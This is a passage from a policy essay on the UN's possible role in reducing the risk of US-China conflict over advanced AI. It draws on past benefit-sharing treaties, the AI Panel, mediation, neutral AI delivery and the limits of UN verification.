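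| Crop seeds (2001 treaty) | Shared seed collections, and payments from some companies that use them | Millions of seed samples, but the first payment from a company's seed sales came in 2018 and was about $119,000 |
| Genetic data (Cali Fund, 2025) | Voluntary payments of 1 percent of profits or 0.1 percent of revenue from companies that use the data | A first contribution of $1,000 |
| Flu virus samples (2011 framework) | $28 million a year from manufacturers, and a share of vaccines in a pandemic | More than $200 million, but no flu pandemic has yet tested the vaccine promise |
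| Outer space (1967 treaty) | Exploration for the benefit of all countries | No payments, because the treaty requires none |

The seabed convention came closest to compulsory technology sharing. It originally required mining companies to transfer technology to an international mining enterprise and to developing countries. President Reagan refused to sign it, partly because of this requirement, and other industrial countries also held back. Governments dropped the requirement in 1994, but the United States still did not join. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining under American law, bypassing the international authority.

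The flu framework delivered more money because poorer countries had something that manufacturers needed. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization after an Australian company developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesians feared they could not afford the vaccine. Under the framework that followed, manufacturers pay about half the running costs of the laboratory network that supplies them with virus samples.

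The framework doesn't cover other viruses, and during the COVID-19 pandemic rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing them, planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered fewer than one billion. India, its main supplier, restricted exports that spring when its own cases surged. A government that had promised to share advanced AI might do the same in a crisis.

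Poorer countries gained more from separate decisions about space technology than from the treaty's general promise. Anyone can use American satellite navigation for free, and since 2008 the United States has given away its Landsat images of the Earth. In 1988 governments reserved an orbital position for every member of the UN's telecommunications agency. Fewer than 20 states joined the 1979 Moon Agreement, which promised a fair division of the Moon's resources, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them.

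Tech Policy Press concludes that past benefit sharing has had mixed results and has rarely reduced imbalances of power. These cases support that view. Sharing worked better when the giver gave up little, as with satellite images, or when the recipients could withhold something valuable. Poorer countries could bargain with data, minerals or access to their markets, and Guterres's financing report notes that leading AI countries need diverse data and foreign markets. But none of these agreements led one great power to share a decisive technology with another.

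### What the UN could usefully add

The Panel can give governments a common account of the dangers. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states can sustain a pause if both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and evidence that both trusted might convince them of that. In Tan's model such evidence would make no difference, because each state expects the same danger whether it deploys its AI first or second. The Panel also can't correct a government's mistakes about its rival's secret projects, since it works from existing research.

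The AI Panel's findings are the easiest contribution for the UN to make, because the Panel is already at work. Its influence may resemble that of the UN's climate panel. The climate panel's first report, in 1990, helped prepare the 1992 climate treaty, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. The US government rejects the AI Panel, so the Panel's findings may reach Washington mainly through American scientists and companies. The Panel's effect on the risk of great-power conflict is probably small but positive.

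The UN can also bring the two powers together, though they hardly need its help while they are talking directly. It could matter more when direct talks become politically difficult. During the Cuban missile crisis, Secretary-General U Thant publicly asked both sides to hold back, which gave Khrushchev a way to keep his ships away from the American blockade without seeming to yield to Kennedy. U Thant was acting in the Secretary-General's political role, which is separate from the UN's development mandate. A yearly AI conference might help officials get to know one another, but it cannot replace a mediator whom both leaders trust.

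The development mandate is better suited to neutral delivery. A UN agency could offer American, Chinese and other AI models together, so that a country could take what it needed without joining either side. The campaign against smallpox shows that rivals can cooperate through a UN agency. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money and many of the experts. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign saved millions of lives, but it did not prevent the Cuban missile crisis or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

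Neutral delivery of AI through the UN would depend on American permission as long as the best chips needed American export licences. Such delivery could ease disputes over which side a country belongs to, like the one in which Washington withdrew its offer to finance Egypt's Aswan High Dam. It would do little about Taiwan or a race between the two leading AI powers, and giving countries more suppliers might slightly weaken the economic ties between rivals.

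The UN can help prevent wars in poor countries, but AI training is a slow way to do it. Virginia Page Fortna found in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) that peacekeepers reduce the risk of another war by more than half. In October 2025 the UN said it would withdraw about a quarter of its peacekeepers for lack of money. Restoring them would probably prevent more deaths in the next few years than an AI fund would. But if civil wars account for only a small part of the risk of great-power war, either measure would reduce that risk only slightly.

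The UN may have most to offer after the great powers have reached their own agreement. In 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft space treaty, and a UN committee helped combine them. The Assembly endorsed the result that December. The UN thus gave every country a treaty to join, with a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and a promise to benefit all countries in the same document. The ban served the superpowers' security, even though the promise led to little sharing of benefits.

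Dennis and colleagues suggest that the Global Dialogue could host discussions of AI benefit sharing, and governments could arrange this at the 2027 review of the Compact. A deal that traded military restraint for technology would still need a new mandate. Such a deal could reduce the risk of war far more than anything else the UN could offer, but only if Washington and Beijing wanted it.

### Beyond the mandate's reach

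The mandate gives the UN no way to change the military balance between the two great powers. UN development programmes serve countries that are far behind in AI, and a $3 billion fund would be tiny compared with the great powers' military budgets. A government that fears a rival will soon be able to disable its nuclear weapons has no reason to feel safer because a third country has received chips and training.

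The UN also cannot check whether either power is holding back. The Panel has no inspectors and no right to enter a data centre. International nuclear inspectors have rights of entry because governments signed agreements granting them. On 24 November 2026, Guterres asked the Security Council to work towards common methods of verifying AI risks and "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Governments would have to agree to give the UN new powers before it could provide either.

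The UN also can't solve the commitment problem, because it can't guarantee the loser of an AI race a share of the gains. The Assembly's resolutions don't bind governments, and contributions to the proposed fund would be voluntary. The Security Council can impose obligations, but if the United States or China won the race, the winner could veto any attempt to enforce its promise.

### Whether to keep development and security apart

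The best evidence for keeping development aid and military AI talks apart is the consensus of 2024. The United States and China supported each other's resolutions on civilian AI, whereas Russia voted against the resolution on military AI later that year. Separation also protects the countries receiving aid. Governments took 13 years to agree even to draft rules on autonomous weapons, and a farmer who needs a rain forecast shouldn't have to wait for such talks to produce a result. If aid depended on progress in military talks, either great power could delay it to gain an advantage in them.

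The drawback of separation is that it leaves out the fear of a decisive military advantage, the strongest reason for either power to race or attack. Guterres told the Council in November that AI had set off an uncontrolled race and that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring. If governments treat training courses and data centres as their contribution to peace, they may feel less pressure to discuss the military systems that frighten their rivals.

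Since 2024, there has also been less reason to think that excluding military AI from the UN's development work keeps both the United States and China involved. The United States voted against appointing a Panel that is barred from addressing military AI, yet it discussed human control of military AI directly with China. Its main objection is to UN authority over AI, civilian or military. Adding military questions to the development programme would therefore be unlikely to regain US support, and would give China and Russia reasons to obstruct the programme too.

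Keeping the programmes separate still seems wiser, as long as governments justify the development work by its benefits to poorer countries. Information can pass between the two without a new mandate. In September, for example, Bengio briefed the Security Council as co-chair of a Panel that the Assembly had created for civilian AI.
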